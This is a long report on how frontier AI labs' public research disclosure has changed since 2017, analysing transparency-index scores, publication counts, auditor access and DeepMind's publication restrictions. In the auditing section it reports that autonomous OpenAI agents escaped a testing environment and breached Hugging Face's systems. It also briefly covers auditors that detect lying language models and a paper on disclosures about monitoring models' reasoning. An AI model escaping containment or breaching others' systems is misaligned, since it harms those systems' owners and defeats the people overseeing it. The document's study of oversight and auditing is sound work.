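# How frontier AI labs' research disclosure has changed since 2017, and what outside safety work lost

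## What frontier labs disclose and who uses it

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. Disclosure is the information a lab makes public about a model or research result. Labs also give some information to regulators and chosen evaluators, and this private disclosure may never reach the public.

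Around 2017, the leading labs published papers that described their methods in enough detail for other teams to rebuild the work. They mostly no longer do this for their best models. According to the *Research and Development* chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index (2026), companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes and training duration for several of the most resource-intensive systems.

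### What goes into a language model

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its architecture specifies how many layers it has, how wide each layer is, and how numbers pass from one layer to the next. The architecture also determines how many parameters the model has, and training sets their values, which are called weights. An outsider who knows only the parameter count doesn't know any of the weights.

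During training, the model repeatedly gets a passage from the training data and predicts the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP. Engineers also have to choose a recipe, which sets how large the adjustments are, how they shrink over time, and how much text the model processes at once. The developer then turns this text predictor into an assistant through post-training, which is further training on, for instance, human judgements of the model's answers. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) places this change at GPT-3.5 in OpenAI's line of models, when users could tell the model what they wanted instead of showing it a pattern to continue.

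A team that wants to rebuild a model needs the architecture, the data (or a close account of how to collect and filter it), the training recipe, the post-training method and enough chips. It does not need the weights, because training produces them. Having the weights also does not show a team how to make them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists reproducibility among the benefits of releasing weights, but says that nobody can reproduce the training from end to end without the datasets and the training code.

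There are many separate facts to disclose about training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on what they reveal, with 20 indicators for data and another nine for compute. The data indicators include the top five sources for each way of acquiring data, what the company paid for licensed material, and what instructions it gave to the people who wrote examples. A lab can write a truthful paragraph about its training data and still omit most of these details.

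### The channels

Conference papers are the most demanding channel, since other researchers referee them before publication. Even so, NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, encourages authors to release code but doesn't let reviewers reject a paper simply for lacking it, unless the code is central to the contribution. *Understanding the Expressive Power and Mechanisms of Transformer for Sequence Modeling* (2024) reprints those guidelines and answers "No" to the question about open code and data, saying that readers can easily reproduce the experiments from the description.

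A preprint is a paper that researchers post online without waiting for peer review. A technical report looks similar, but it is the developer's own account of how it built a model and how the model performs, and it is usually not peer reviewed. In a system card, the developer describes a released model's tests, risks and safeguards, but may say very little about how it made the model. Blog posts, model pages and release notes contain announcements, benchmark scores and practical limits, such as how much text the model can take in.

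Afridi and colleagues note that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each came with a substantial research-style document, whereas users of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4.1 or the GPT-5 models have to piece together information from model pages, release notes and system cards. Afridi and colleagues also find that more people put the newer models to practical use, but that these models come with less detail for researchers.

Labs can also release code, model weights, or access to a model through an API. Code shows exactly what the engineers did, including steps they forgot to write down. A model is "open-weight" if anyone may download its weights. An API gives people black-box access, which means they can send inputs to a model over the internet and get outputs back, while the weights stay on the company's machines. White-box access also lets them see the weights and the activations, the intermediate numbers that a model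 computes while it processes an input.

An API often gives access to a larger system, not just a model. The company may put a hidden instruction in front of the user's text, filter the reply, or attach search and other tools. OpenAI describes GPT-5 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them. An outsider who sees odd behaviour cannot tell which part produced it. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) call this the credit assignment problem in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, and they see no reliable way around it for outsiders studying a closed product.

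### Three outside users

To check whether a result holds, replicators need the full method if the result is a method. If it is a finding about an existing model, they need that same model, unchanged, and closed products tend to change. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether models could identify prime numbers, in which the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave results that differed by as much as 60% from those of the March versions. Both of those GPT-3.5 versions are no longer available, so nobody can rerun the test on them. Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that lets users pick an exact version, commits to keeping it available and backs both promises with assurances. Researchers who have downloaded a model's weights can keep using the same version.

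Some research can be done with a closed model. One deceptive answer is enough to prove that a product can deceive, and researchers studying how chatbots affect the public should probably study the chatbots the public uses. It is harder to determine how often a product deceives, or why, when its model is closed.

Auditors, who check a company's claims about safety and security, have different needs. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend giving them access to model internals, training processes, compute allocation, governance records and staff, in proportion to the confidence the audit is supposed to provide. They think many of these details are legitimately confidential, so they recommend auditing rather than relying on transparency alone. Auditing could therefore in principle improve while public disclosure shrinks, as long as private disclosure grows.

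The auditor also needs the right model. A finding holds for one version, with one set of safeguards, deployed in one way, and Brundage and colleagues warn that it can become misleading within days or weeks. Sometimes the auditor does not get the model at all. In 2026 autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The outside investigators could not query the main model involved, as Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) recount in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

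How much of a model's internals an auditor needs to see depends on the question being asked. Goyal and colleagues tried to measure this by training small neural networks to act as auditors and varying each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make, and how many of a model's layers it could read.

- To estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people, queries and size mattered more than access.
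- To catch a developer who passes off the model's response to some other input as the real one, access was decisive.
- To spot lies by four large language models, the first hidden layer that the researchers opened up was the crucial one, and extra data and compute helped modestly.

The first two tasks used small classifiers that Goyal and colleagues trained themselves, so the results are better evidence that the access needed varies by task than of how much access an audit of a frontier model would need.

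Interpretability researchers study a model's weights and activations to try to work out how its internal parts produce its output. *Beyond Release* (2025) gives interpretability as its example of research that often requires weights. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model whose developer provides the internal states. They conclude that a closed model is not enough for this kind of work, and that an open-weight model "sometimes" is. Tracing a behaviour to its origin in training may also require the data, the training code and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). A few models, including Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM, come with all of these.

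Researchers can examine a model's internal states without downloading it. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US research facility, gives them free access to those of widely used open-weight models. A lab could in principle offer similar access to a closed model.

### The starting point

The baseline is a Google paper on machine translation from June 2017. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer, the architecture behind most of today's large language models. They gave the number of layers (six to read the source sentence, six to write the translation), the width of each, and the parameter counts of a base version and a big one, 65 million and 213 million. They trained on standard research datasets, the larger of them 36 million English–French sentence pairs. They reported what happened when they changed one design choice at a time.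 They even printed the rule for the learning rate, which sets the size of the nudge at each training step:

$$lrate = d_{model}^{-0.5} \cdot \min(step^{-0.5},\ step \cdot warmup^{-1.5})$$

Here $d_{model}$ is the width of the model, 512 in the base version, and $warmup$ is 4,000 steps. The learning rate rises linearly during those steps, then falls in proportion to the inverse square root of the step number. A reimplementation can fail if it gets this schedule wrong. Rush (2018) warns readers that the formula is very important in *The Annotated Transformer*, a line-by-line reimplementation from Harvard.

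*Attention Is All You Need* also gives enough detail for a reader to check its compute figure. It reports training the base model for 12 hours (43,200 seconds) on eight chips and assumes 9.5 trillion operations per second for each chip. Multiplying these numbers gives the paper's figure of 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations.

Other teams rebuilt the transformer. By December 2017 Amazon had one in its own translation toolkit. *Sockeye* (Hieber, Domhan and colleagues, 2017) compared it with the models in other toolkits on two language pairs, and it performed best. Rush implemented the transformer in about 400 lines of library code, though it was widely thought to be hard to implement correctly. A fuller replication in OpenNMT, the toolkit behind Rush's code, scored 26.9 on English-to-German translation, compared with 27.3 for the original paper's base model. These are BLEU scores, which measure overlap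 with human translations. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) later reported a rerun that scored 25.52 on the development set, close to the original 25.8.

The written paper was only part of why others could rebuild the transformer. Vaswani and colleagues also linked their code, so anyone rebuilding the model could look up details missing from the text. *Paper2Code* (2025) describes a program that turns papers into working code, and the program's plan for the transformer notes that the text never specifies whether training used gradient clipping, which limits the size of each adjustment to the model's weights. Training also took only twelve hours on one machine, which was within reach of a university group. A model that takes thousands of chips would be out of such a group's reach even if it were fully disclosed.

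OpenAI said early on that it did not expect this kind of openness to last. Its Charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, commits the company to providing public goods. OpenAI wrote that this then meant publishing most of its research, but it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing" and that sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. Michaelov and colleagues point to a different motive, saying that information about commercial models has become scarce because developers want to preserve their competitive advantage. In *Our principles* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, makes no commitment either way on publishing research, but he calls the company's early nervousness about releasing the weights of GPT-2 misplaced.

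OpenAI's forecast was about publishing, which is only one way a lab can become less open. A lab can publish fewer research papers, which can be measured by counting them. It can publish as many documents as before but put less in them, which can be measured by scoring them against a fixed list. It can withhold particular facts, such as the parameter count, which have to be tracked model by model. It can also restrict who may use a model and how deeply, which shows up in access terms rather than in papers. These changes do not have to happen together. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba would count as open on access, because they have all let anyone download the weights of their flagship models. But they have been rather closed about training, and they averaged 30 out of 100 on the index that Wan and colleagues compiled in 2025, compared with about 41 for all 13 companies.

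## Choosing what to measure and keeping the years comparable

DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba's average score of 30 depends partly on what they disclosed and partly on how Wan and colleagues measured it. Wan and colleagues had to choose which companies to score, which model to score each one on, which questions to ask, and how much a company had to reveal to earn a point. Different choices would have produced different scores, so if the choices change between years, scores can change even when no company has changed what it discloses.

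### Setting up the measurement

The first choice is which labs to include. A fixed panel tracks the same companies every year, so newcomers can't change the average, but it leaves out labs that become important later. A panel chosen in 2017 could not have included Anthropic or xAI, which did not exist yet, and one chosen in 2023 would probably have missed DeepSeek. A sample that changes with the industry can include these labs, but its average shifts whenever a secretive company joins or an open one leaves. It is best to calculate both averages.

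The unit can be a lab, a model or a document, and a lab's score is often a score for just one of its models. Wan and colleagues scored OpenAI on o3, a closed model, and gave it 35 out of 100. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark of language models for the public sector, used its own transparency checklist and gave two open-weight OpenAI models 31 out of 42 points each, which tied them for third place among 39 models. The gap has more than one cause, since the checklists differ as well as the models, but either result alone would give a one-sided picture of OpenAI.

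Scoring documents can hide the lack of disclosure that a researcher wants to measure, because a model without a document drops out of the sample. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) scored 41 releases from 17 families of open models on 24 questions about pretraining, the long first stage of training that produces the text predictor. It normally included a release only if the developer had written a technical report or research paper. Its Llama series ends at Llama 3.1. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), so that model would not normally have qualified.

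Islam and Zaman scored what they could find during their 2026 audit and did not try to reconstruct what each developer had published on release day. Older models have had longer to accumulate documentation, so newer ones could appear less well documented even if their developers had disclosed just as much at the same age.

The hardest part is deciding what counts as disclosed. If a lab describes its data filtering in one report and doesn't mention it in the next, it may have kept the old method or dropped it. Islam and Zaman credit the newer model only if its documents state that the old description still applies. They compared 24 pairs of neighbouring releases and found that the score fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Some of those falls may come from developers who kept their old practices but didn't document them again. Islam and Zaman also gave no point to developers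 who reported how many chip-hours a model took but said too little about the method or the stage of training.

Sometimes a company lacks a fact, for instance because only its cloud provider knows how much energy the training used. Wan and colleagues still give the point if the company admits this and names the party that knows. If a contract forbids disclosure, they generally give the point as long as the company is clear about the contract. This is fair to the company, but a point doesn't always correspond to a fact an outsider can use.

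### How the Transparency Index works

The Foundation Model Transparency Index (Wan et al., 2025) is one of very few measures of AI companies' disclosure that cover several years. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that people adapt to many uses. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and MIT have produced three editions of the index, the latest with researchers at Berkeley.

Each edition has 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each, in three domains. Upstream indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour, compute and code. Model indicators cover the model itself, including its size, capabilities, risks and safeguards. Downstream indicators cover what happens after release, such as usage policies and effects on society. The designers wanted every indicator to be "concrete, specific, and decidable". One of the original indicators, for example, is whether the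 developer discloses the size of its model.

The researchers gathered information differently for each edition. For the first, whose journal version is *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), they systematically searched the internet for what ten companies had made public about one flagship model each. All ten companies replied when they saw their draft scores, and eight contested some of them. The final scores averaged 37 and ranged from 12 for Amazon to 54 for Meta.

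About six months later, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) kept the same 100 indicators but relied on reports from developers instead of the researchers' own searches. Of the 19 developers asked to report on all the indicators, 14 did. The researchers changed the method because searches can miss information and take a lot of time, and because a public statement may bear on an indicator only indirectly, so that the scorer has to guess. Companies could also include facts in their reports that they had never published before. The average score rose to 58.

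For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues rewrote the questions and contacted 23 companies, but only seven wrote reports. Participation fell from 74% to 30%, according to the project's results page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Wan and colleagues then prepared reports themselves for six more companies: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. They searched public sources by hand and also ran an AI agent over the same material. The agent found extra information on an average of 13 indicators per company, and missed information that the humans had found on eight. Researchers probably overlooked some information in 2023 too, when they had no agent. The average score for the 13 companies in 2025 was 40.69.

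### Why 37, 58 and 40.69 do not form a series

These averages probably exaggerate both the improvement in 2024 and the fall that followed, because much of the improvement came from asking developers for information. In 2024 the average developer disclosed something new on 16.6 indicators during the scoring process. Some of these disclosures may not have earned a point, but if all of them did, the average without them would have been about 41, not far above the previous year's 37.

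AI21 Labs is the extreme case. Bommasani and colleagues scored the company on the same model, Jurassic-2, with the same questions in 2023 and 2024, and its score rose from 25 to 75. OpenAI, scored on GPT-4 both times, gained one point.

Facts companies supply on request are still useful, since the researchers publish the reports and anyone can read them. But the 2023 scores measured what companies had published without Stanford's questionnaire, while the 2024 scores also included what they were willing to publish in response to it. Bommasani and colleagues also question, in a footnote to the 2024 edition, whether information is really transparent if a thorough search fails to find it.

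In 2025, only nine of the 100 indicators stayed exactly the same, while 36 were reworked and 55 were new. Many are stricter. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point with any clear description of its model's capabilities, even one as uninformative as "text generation". Now it must list the capabilities that it specifically optimised for in post-training. Other changes are more lenient, such as asking for the five largest data sources instead of all of them. Nobody has rescored the 2024 reports on the 2025 indicators, so it is hard to know how many points companies lost because of the changes.

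Scores also vary with who wrote the report. In 2025, companies that wrote their own scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers prepared. This could be partly because secretive companies are less likely to write reports. Wan and colleagues checked this with six indicators that a company can meet only by making something public, such as model weights or a change log. Companies that wrote reports met 4.6 of these on average, and the others met 3.5. So the companies that declined to write reports seem less open, but by a smaller margin than their total scores suggest.

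Anthropic and Mistral both wrote their own reports in 2024 but had the researchers write them in 2025. Anthropic's score fell by 5 points and Mistral's by 37. Mistral had also replaced its flagship, the open-weight Mistral 7B, with the closed Medium 3, so its fall has at least two causes besides the new questions. Anthropic did engage with the researchers after seeing its draft score, which helps a company's final score. Across all 13 companies, scores rose by an average of 9.7 points between the first draft and the final version.

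### What happened to the same companies

Comparing the same companies each year removes one of these problems, the change of sample from ten companies to 14 and then 13. From 2024 to 2025, Amazon fell by 2 points, Anthropic by 5, Google by 6, OpenAI by 14 and Meta by 29. Their average fall was 11.2 points, whereas the headline average fell by about 17. With AI21 Labs, which fell from 75 to 66, the average fall for the six companies that appear in every edition was 10.8.

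| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average of all six | 35.8 | 53.8 | 43.0 |
| Average without AI21 Labs and Amazon | 44.5 | 51.8 | 38.3 |

Over the whole period, the panel average rose by about 7 points. The increase came entirely from AI21 Labs and Amazon, which had the most room to improve. The average for the other four, the frontier labs, fell by about 6 points. Anthropic gained 10 points and Google gained one, while OpenAI lost 13 and Meta lost 23. Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores of the six in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025.

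A larger panel, of nine companies, covers only 2024 and 2025. Its average fell just 6 points, from 55.3 to 49.2, because IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, rose from 56 to 72. The change in which companies were scored therefore accounts for about 11 of the 17 points in the headline fall. The five developers that dropped out after 2024 had averaged 62.6, and the four that joined in 2025 averaged 21.5.

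These calculations don't correct for the new questions, so a company that disclosed exactly the same things in both years might still have lost points. Comparing companies with each other is safer, because they were all scored on the same indicators in 2025. Meta and IBM were four points apart in 2024 and 64 points apart in 2025, which a harder test can't explain. Effort might explain some of the change, since IBM laid out almost all its answers in the format of the examples the researchers provided.

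The most direct evidence comes from individual facts that a company disclosed one year and withheld the next. For example, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. There are enough such cases that Meta and OpenAI probably did become less forthcoming. But the 17-point fall is a poor estimate of how much the industry changed, and Stanford HAI itself introduces it with the words "With this change in criteria in mind".

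### The spread, and the lack of a 2026 edition

The 2025 scores range from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. Only IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs got more than half the points. OpenAI's score of 35 is the median, and without IBM the average would be 36.2.

Wan and colleagues conclude from this spread that disclosure mostly depends on how much each company cares about it, since companies in the same market scored both 95 and 14. This is plausible, but IBM is not a close comparison for a frontier lab. IBM puts the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, and it sells to businesses that want to know what they are buying. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta all scored between 31 and 46. For these five, Wan and colleagues suggest instead that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little to gain from a very good one.

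No 2026 edition had appeared by 5 December 2026. Wan and colleagues' paper came out in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, so a citation with that date may still refer to the 2025 scores, which apply to the models that were flagships in May 2025. Wan and colleagues expected disclosure about training data to improve in the next edition, because the EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of that data.

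### Checks to make of any transparency score

Independent double scoring is the first thing to look for. In 2025 two researchers separately scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of them, up from about 85% in both earlier editions. They disagreed on the other 138, more than ten per company on average, and settled those by discussion. That much disagreement between trained people reading the same text makes Amazon's fall of 2 points and Anthropic's of 5 look less meaningful.

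Other audits have weaker checks on their scoring. Islam and Zaman had an AI model, GPT-5.6, propose the scores, and then each of them checked the scores in turn. The second checker could see the earlier decisions, so they did not calculate an agreement rate. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) grades Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on what they disclose about monitoring their models' written reasoning. It uses a scale from 1 to 5 but defines only 1 and 5, so another reader could easily give a 2 or a 4 where the paper gives a 3. Two of the authors assigned the scores and consulted outside researchers, but there were no independent raters. The paper acknowledges both weaknesses.

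The Transparency Index weights every indicator equally, so publishing terms of use, which all 13 companies do, counts as much as releasing the model's weights. Topics with more indicators therefore have more influence on the total. The 2025 edition has twelve indicators on acquiring data and one on access to code. Someone attempting a replication should probably ignore the total and look at the upstream domain, where the average was 9.2 out of 34, compared with 17.8 out of 36 downstream. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored 3 or less upstream.

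A total can also stay the same while the facts behind it change. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two fully open models, both scored 17 out of 24 in Islam and Zaman's audit, but OLMo 3 gained three indicators and lost three others, including the compute used for the final training run. Across all 24 pairs of releases, Islam and Zaman counted 28 gains and 38 losses. A researcher who needs a particular fact should look up the indicator for it.

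Percentages from different checklists are not comparable. The 39 models in *MÖVE* averaged 64% on 21 questions about the documentation the EU's AI Act calls for, while the companies in the 2025 Transparency Index averaged 41%. The two checklists cover different models, and their questions differ in difficulty. A zero on any of these checklists means the scorers did not find a sufficient disclosure, though the company may still have done the work in private.

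Ties between scorers and companies are also worth checking. The Stanford centre that houses the Transparency Index has partnerships with Google and IBM, and one of the paper's authors took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues disclose these ties and state that the partnerships did not affect the scoring and that the scores were final before their colleague moved.

Redoing the sums is also a good idea. Wan and colleagues give Anthropic's score as 43 and Meta's as 28 in one passage, but as 46 and 31 elsewhere. Only the second pair is consistent with the published average of 40.69.

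## Counting research publications

Counting papers requires no checklist, and in principle anyone can extend the count back to 2017, six years before the first Transparency Index. But two people counting the same lab's papers can get very different totals, depending on where they look, which papers they attribute to the lab, and which kinds they include.

### How to count a lab's papers

Researchers usually start with a large database such as OpenAlex, which is free and includes most preprints. OpenAlex leaves out papers that companies post only on their own websites, and it has none from Anthropic. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) therefore also collected research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They counted 62 papers and research posts from Anthropic between January 2020 and March 2025.

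The next step is to match authors to employers, but researchers write the same employer's name in different ways. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) ranks companies by number of papers, using the affiliations in conference PDFs. Microsoft Research Asia came first with 612 papers, and the rest of Microsoft was listed separately in third place with 407. Merging the two would give Microsoft up to 1,019 papers, nearly twice as many as Alibaba in second place.

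Reorganisations cause a similar problem. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 but merged it with Google Brain, its other big AI group, only in April 2023. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) counts DeepMind alone before the merger and the combined Google DeepMind after it. A count made this way can jump in 2023 even if nobody at Google published more. Counting all of Google throughout is safer.

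The same work can appear as a blog post, a preprint and a conference paper, so a count should include it only once, dated by its first public appearance. Otherwise a slow review moves the paper into a later year.

Many AI papers have authors from several institutions, and there are at least three ways to share out the credit:

- The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of a Georgetown University research centre, gives full credit to every organisation. In the example in ETO's *Documentation*, a paper with two authors from Microsoft, one from the University of Texas and one from Pfizer counts as one paper for Microsoft and one for Pfizer.
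- Strauss and colleagues divide the credit by the number of authors, so if two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper. This reduced the total for the five companies they studied from 2,157 to 1,527.
- A lead-author rule counts a paper only if the first author works at the lab, or in some studies the corresponding author, who handles enquiries about the paper. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* uses a mixed version, accepting a paper if its first author works at the lab or if the lab has put it on its website.

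Counting only papers whose lead author works at the lab is the best of these methods for studying what a lab chooses to disclose, since a lab has less say over a paper that a university group leads. Counting papers with any author from the lab is better for studying how much its staff still take part in open science.

Anyone counting papers also has to sort them by subject. For a study of disclosure, the useful categories are methods for building models, safety, applications, and results that a model produced, such as a mathematical proof. Strauss and colleagues searched OpenAlex for titles and abstracts with terms like "language model", "GPT" and "transformer", then used OpenAI's o3-mini to identify the safety papers. Their search excludes a robotics paper that uses none of these terms. But they counted all the research on Anthropic's and OpenAI's own websites as generative AI, so they applied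 the search terms to Google's papers but not to some of OpenAI's.

The papers that matter most here explain how a lab built its best models, and they are hard to identify with keywords or an AI classifier. A paper can propose a new training method and test it on a small model without mentioning whether the lab's flagship uses it. Somebody has to read the papers to identify the relevant ones.

A raw count usually needs to be divided by the field's total output or the lab's staff. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that five leading AI conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. A lab that published 100 papers at those conferences in both years would have gone from about 8% of the total to less than 1%. Dividing by staff is harder, because companies rarely reveal how many researchers they employ. ETO's *Alphabet (including Google)* lists 9,420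 AI articles from 2013 to 2023 and about 5,658 AI workers, or 1.7 articles per worker. But this divides a decade of papers by the workforce on a single date, so it can't show whether the typical researcher now publishes less.

### What the counts show since 2017

There is no reliable public series of yearly publication counts from 2017 to 2026 for Google and DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. ETO's dataset comes closest. It lists yearly counts for each company and marks the years with incomplete data, but ETO last updated it in October 2025 and archived it in May 2026, so it has no data for the most recent year.

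ETO's totals also change between versions. By December 2024, ETO's *Private-sector AI-Related Activity Tracker* listed 11,213 AI articles for Alphabet, 19% more than the 9,420 on the earlier page. The increase may include both new papers and old ones that ETO had missed. Comparisons between years are therefore more reliable when all the figures come from the same version.

Strauss and colleagues counted 64 papers from OpenAI and 62 from Anthropic between January 2020 and March 2025, after dividing the credit for each paper among its authors. These are totals for the whole period, so they do not show whether output rose or fell. The count for Meta is probably too low, because the study did not collect papers from Meta's website.

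The evidence on trends is patchy. ETO calculates that Alphabet's public AI research grew by an average of 20.8% a year from 2018 to 2021. Strauss and colleagues report a fall in company papers between 2023 and 2024, steepest at Google DeepMind. The two sources use different databases and different definitions of a relevant paper, so together they are only weak evidence that Google's output rose into the early 2020s and then shrank. Databases also add papers late, which can make the count for the latest year too low.

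Output per researcher may have started falling much earlier. Page and Heston (2020), in *The U.S. AI Industry's Demand for AI-Skilled Researchers Is Increasing*, found that Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft published AI papers at a roughly constant rate from 2013 to 2019, while their job postings for machine learning researchers rose sharply. Job postings are a rough guide to hiring. Leading labs published their main methods during this period, so a fall in papers per researcher is not by itself good evidence of secrecy.

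A falling share of the field's papers doesn't necessarily mean that companies publish less. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) found that the percentage of AI papers with industry funding has declined by 14% since 2020, but the field grew so fast that the number of such papers could have risen. Industry funding also doesn't imply industry authorship, because companies pay for a lot of university research. The same study found that 12% of industry-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding, so a smaller share of papers has not meant a small influence.

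### One lab under three rules

The choice of counting rule can reverse the trend in a lab's publications. No published series seems to count the same lab's work in all three ways (by any author, by lead author, and with blog posts included), so the numbers below are invented.

Suppose a lab's researchers lead 60 papers in the first year and help with 40 led by other institutions. The lab also publishes 10 blog posts with research that appears in no paper. In the second year, its researchers lead 40 papers, but they help with 80 led by other institutions, and the lab publishes 60 such posts.

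| What is counted | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with any author from the lab | 100 | 120 | +20% |
| Papers with a lead author from the lab | 60 | 40 | −33% |
| Lead-author papers plus research posts | 70 | 100 | +43% |

All three rows are correct. The lab's own work has moved from papers to its website, while its staff have joined more outside projects. Whether outsiders can now learn more or less depends on what the posts contain. They could easily learn more from 60 detailed posts with code than from the 20 lost papers, but would learn much less if the posts were short announcements.

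Labs publish some research as posts rather than papers, and whether a count includes these posts greatly changes the totals for Anthropic and OpenAI in particular. Strauss and colleagues include research posts but exclude system cards, product promotion and posts that only repeat a paper. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* excludes anything not released as a paper.

### The 2026 study of AI startups

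In July 2026, John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies how science works, and his colleagues posted "Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups" on the preprint site bioRxiv. According to 许 (2026), in the China Science Daily article *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, they searched for papers from all 317 AI unicorns (private companies worth more than $1 billion) that had existed between 1998 and 2025. They counted a paper only if its first or corresponding author worked at the company.

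They found 2,077 papers, 1,389 of them peer-reviewed and 688 preprints. More than half of the companies had none. In 2025 the companies accounted for about one in 1,000 AI papers. The top 5% of companies, about 16 of them, received more than 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%. Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more papers that met the rule.

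Ioannidis finds it contradictory that a field with supposedly leading scientific potential contributes so little to the scientific literature. He asks how else anyone could judge whether the companies' statements are true and reproducible. He raised a similar concern in 2015 about Theranos, the blood-testing company that later turned out to have committed fraud.

The study is good evidence that most AI startups contribute little to the formal literature, but much weaker evidence about frontier labs. It excludes Google and Meta because they are public companies, and most of the 317 startups it covers do not train frontier models. It also leaves out blog posts and system cards. The figure of eight OpenAI employees partly reflects the study's counting rule, since a paper with 100 authors usually has only one first author and one or two corresponding authors. A total for 1998 to 2025 also can't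 show whether OpenAI publishes less than it did in 2017.

Other researchers told reporters they were not surprised by the findings, given how the industry works. Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas pointed out that a drug company can publish a finding and still protect it with a patent, while an AI company often gains little from disclosure. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta said that Google's transformer paper had become a cautionary tale because Google patented parts of the technology but nobody pays it for them.

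Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face objected to the study's measure. He said startups move faster than peer review, so many of them release models, code and data through blog posts and technical reports, which the study did not track. He thinks it matters little whether a result appears in a journal or on a blog, as long as the company releases enough code, data or weights for others to check the result and build on it.

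Ghosh is right that a journal paper is neither necessary nor sufficient for replication. Counting blog posts is a poor remedy, because many of them contain no code, data or weights. According to 许, Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks AI research, whether companies publish it or keep it secret, could speed up the development of models that cause serious social and safety problems. If she is right, a higher publication count is not always better for safety.

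### Publication rules inside the labs

A publication count includes only the papers that a lab released. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who said the purpose was to protect the company's lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The new rules included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers had to convince several people that a paper deserved publication. One researcher, quoted in Márquez's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now."

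DeepMind also stopped some papers altogether, according to the scientists. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that these contained sensitive information about Google's Gemini models or comparisons that made Gemini look bad. DeepMind also reportedly blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT to avoid looking hostile to a competitor.

Berkowitz reports in *Shifting Tides* that the company replied that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. It said that with the changes, researchers waste less effort because they learn early what they can publish. It also said it follows a responsible disclosure policy for security flaws, which gives the affected company time to fix a flaw before the details become public.

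Both accounts could be true, because DeepMind could publish hundreds of papers and still hold back the few that competitors would most like to read. An embargo also has little lasting effect on yearly counts. If a lab finishes 100 papers a year at a steady pace and starts delaying all of them by six months, it will publish 50 in the first year and 100 in every year after that, but outsiders will stay six months behind. If a lab also blocks unfavourable comparisons, the papers it does publish will make its models look better than they are, and counting papers can't correct for that bias.

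A separate dispute at DeepMind became public in November 2026. Employees protested against contracts that forbid them to criticise the company for life. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google answered that it does not apply the restriction to former employees and has changed the contracts for new employees. The old contracts remain in dispute.

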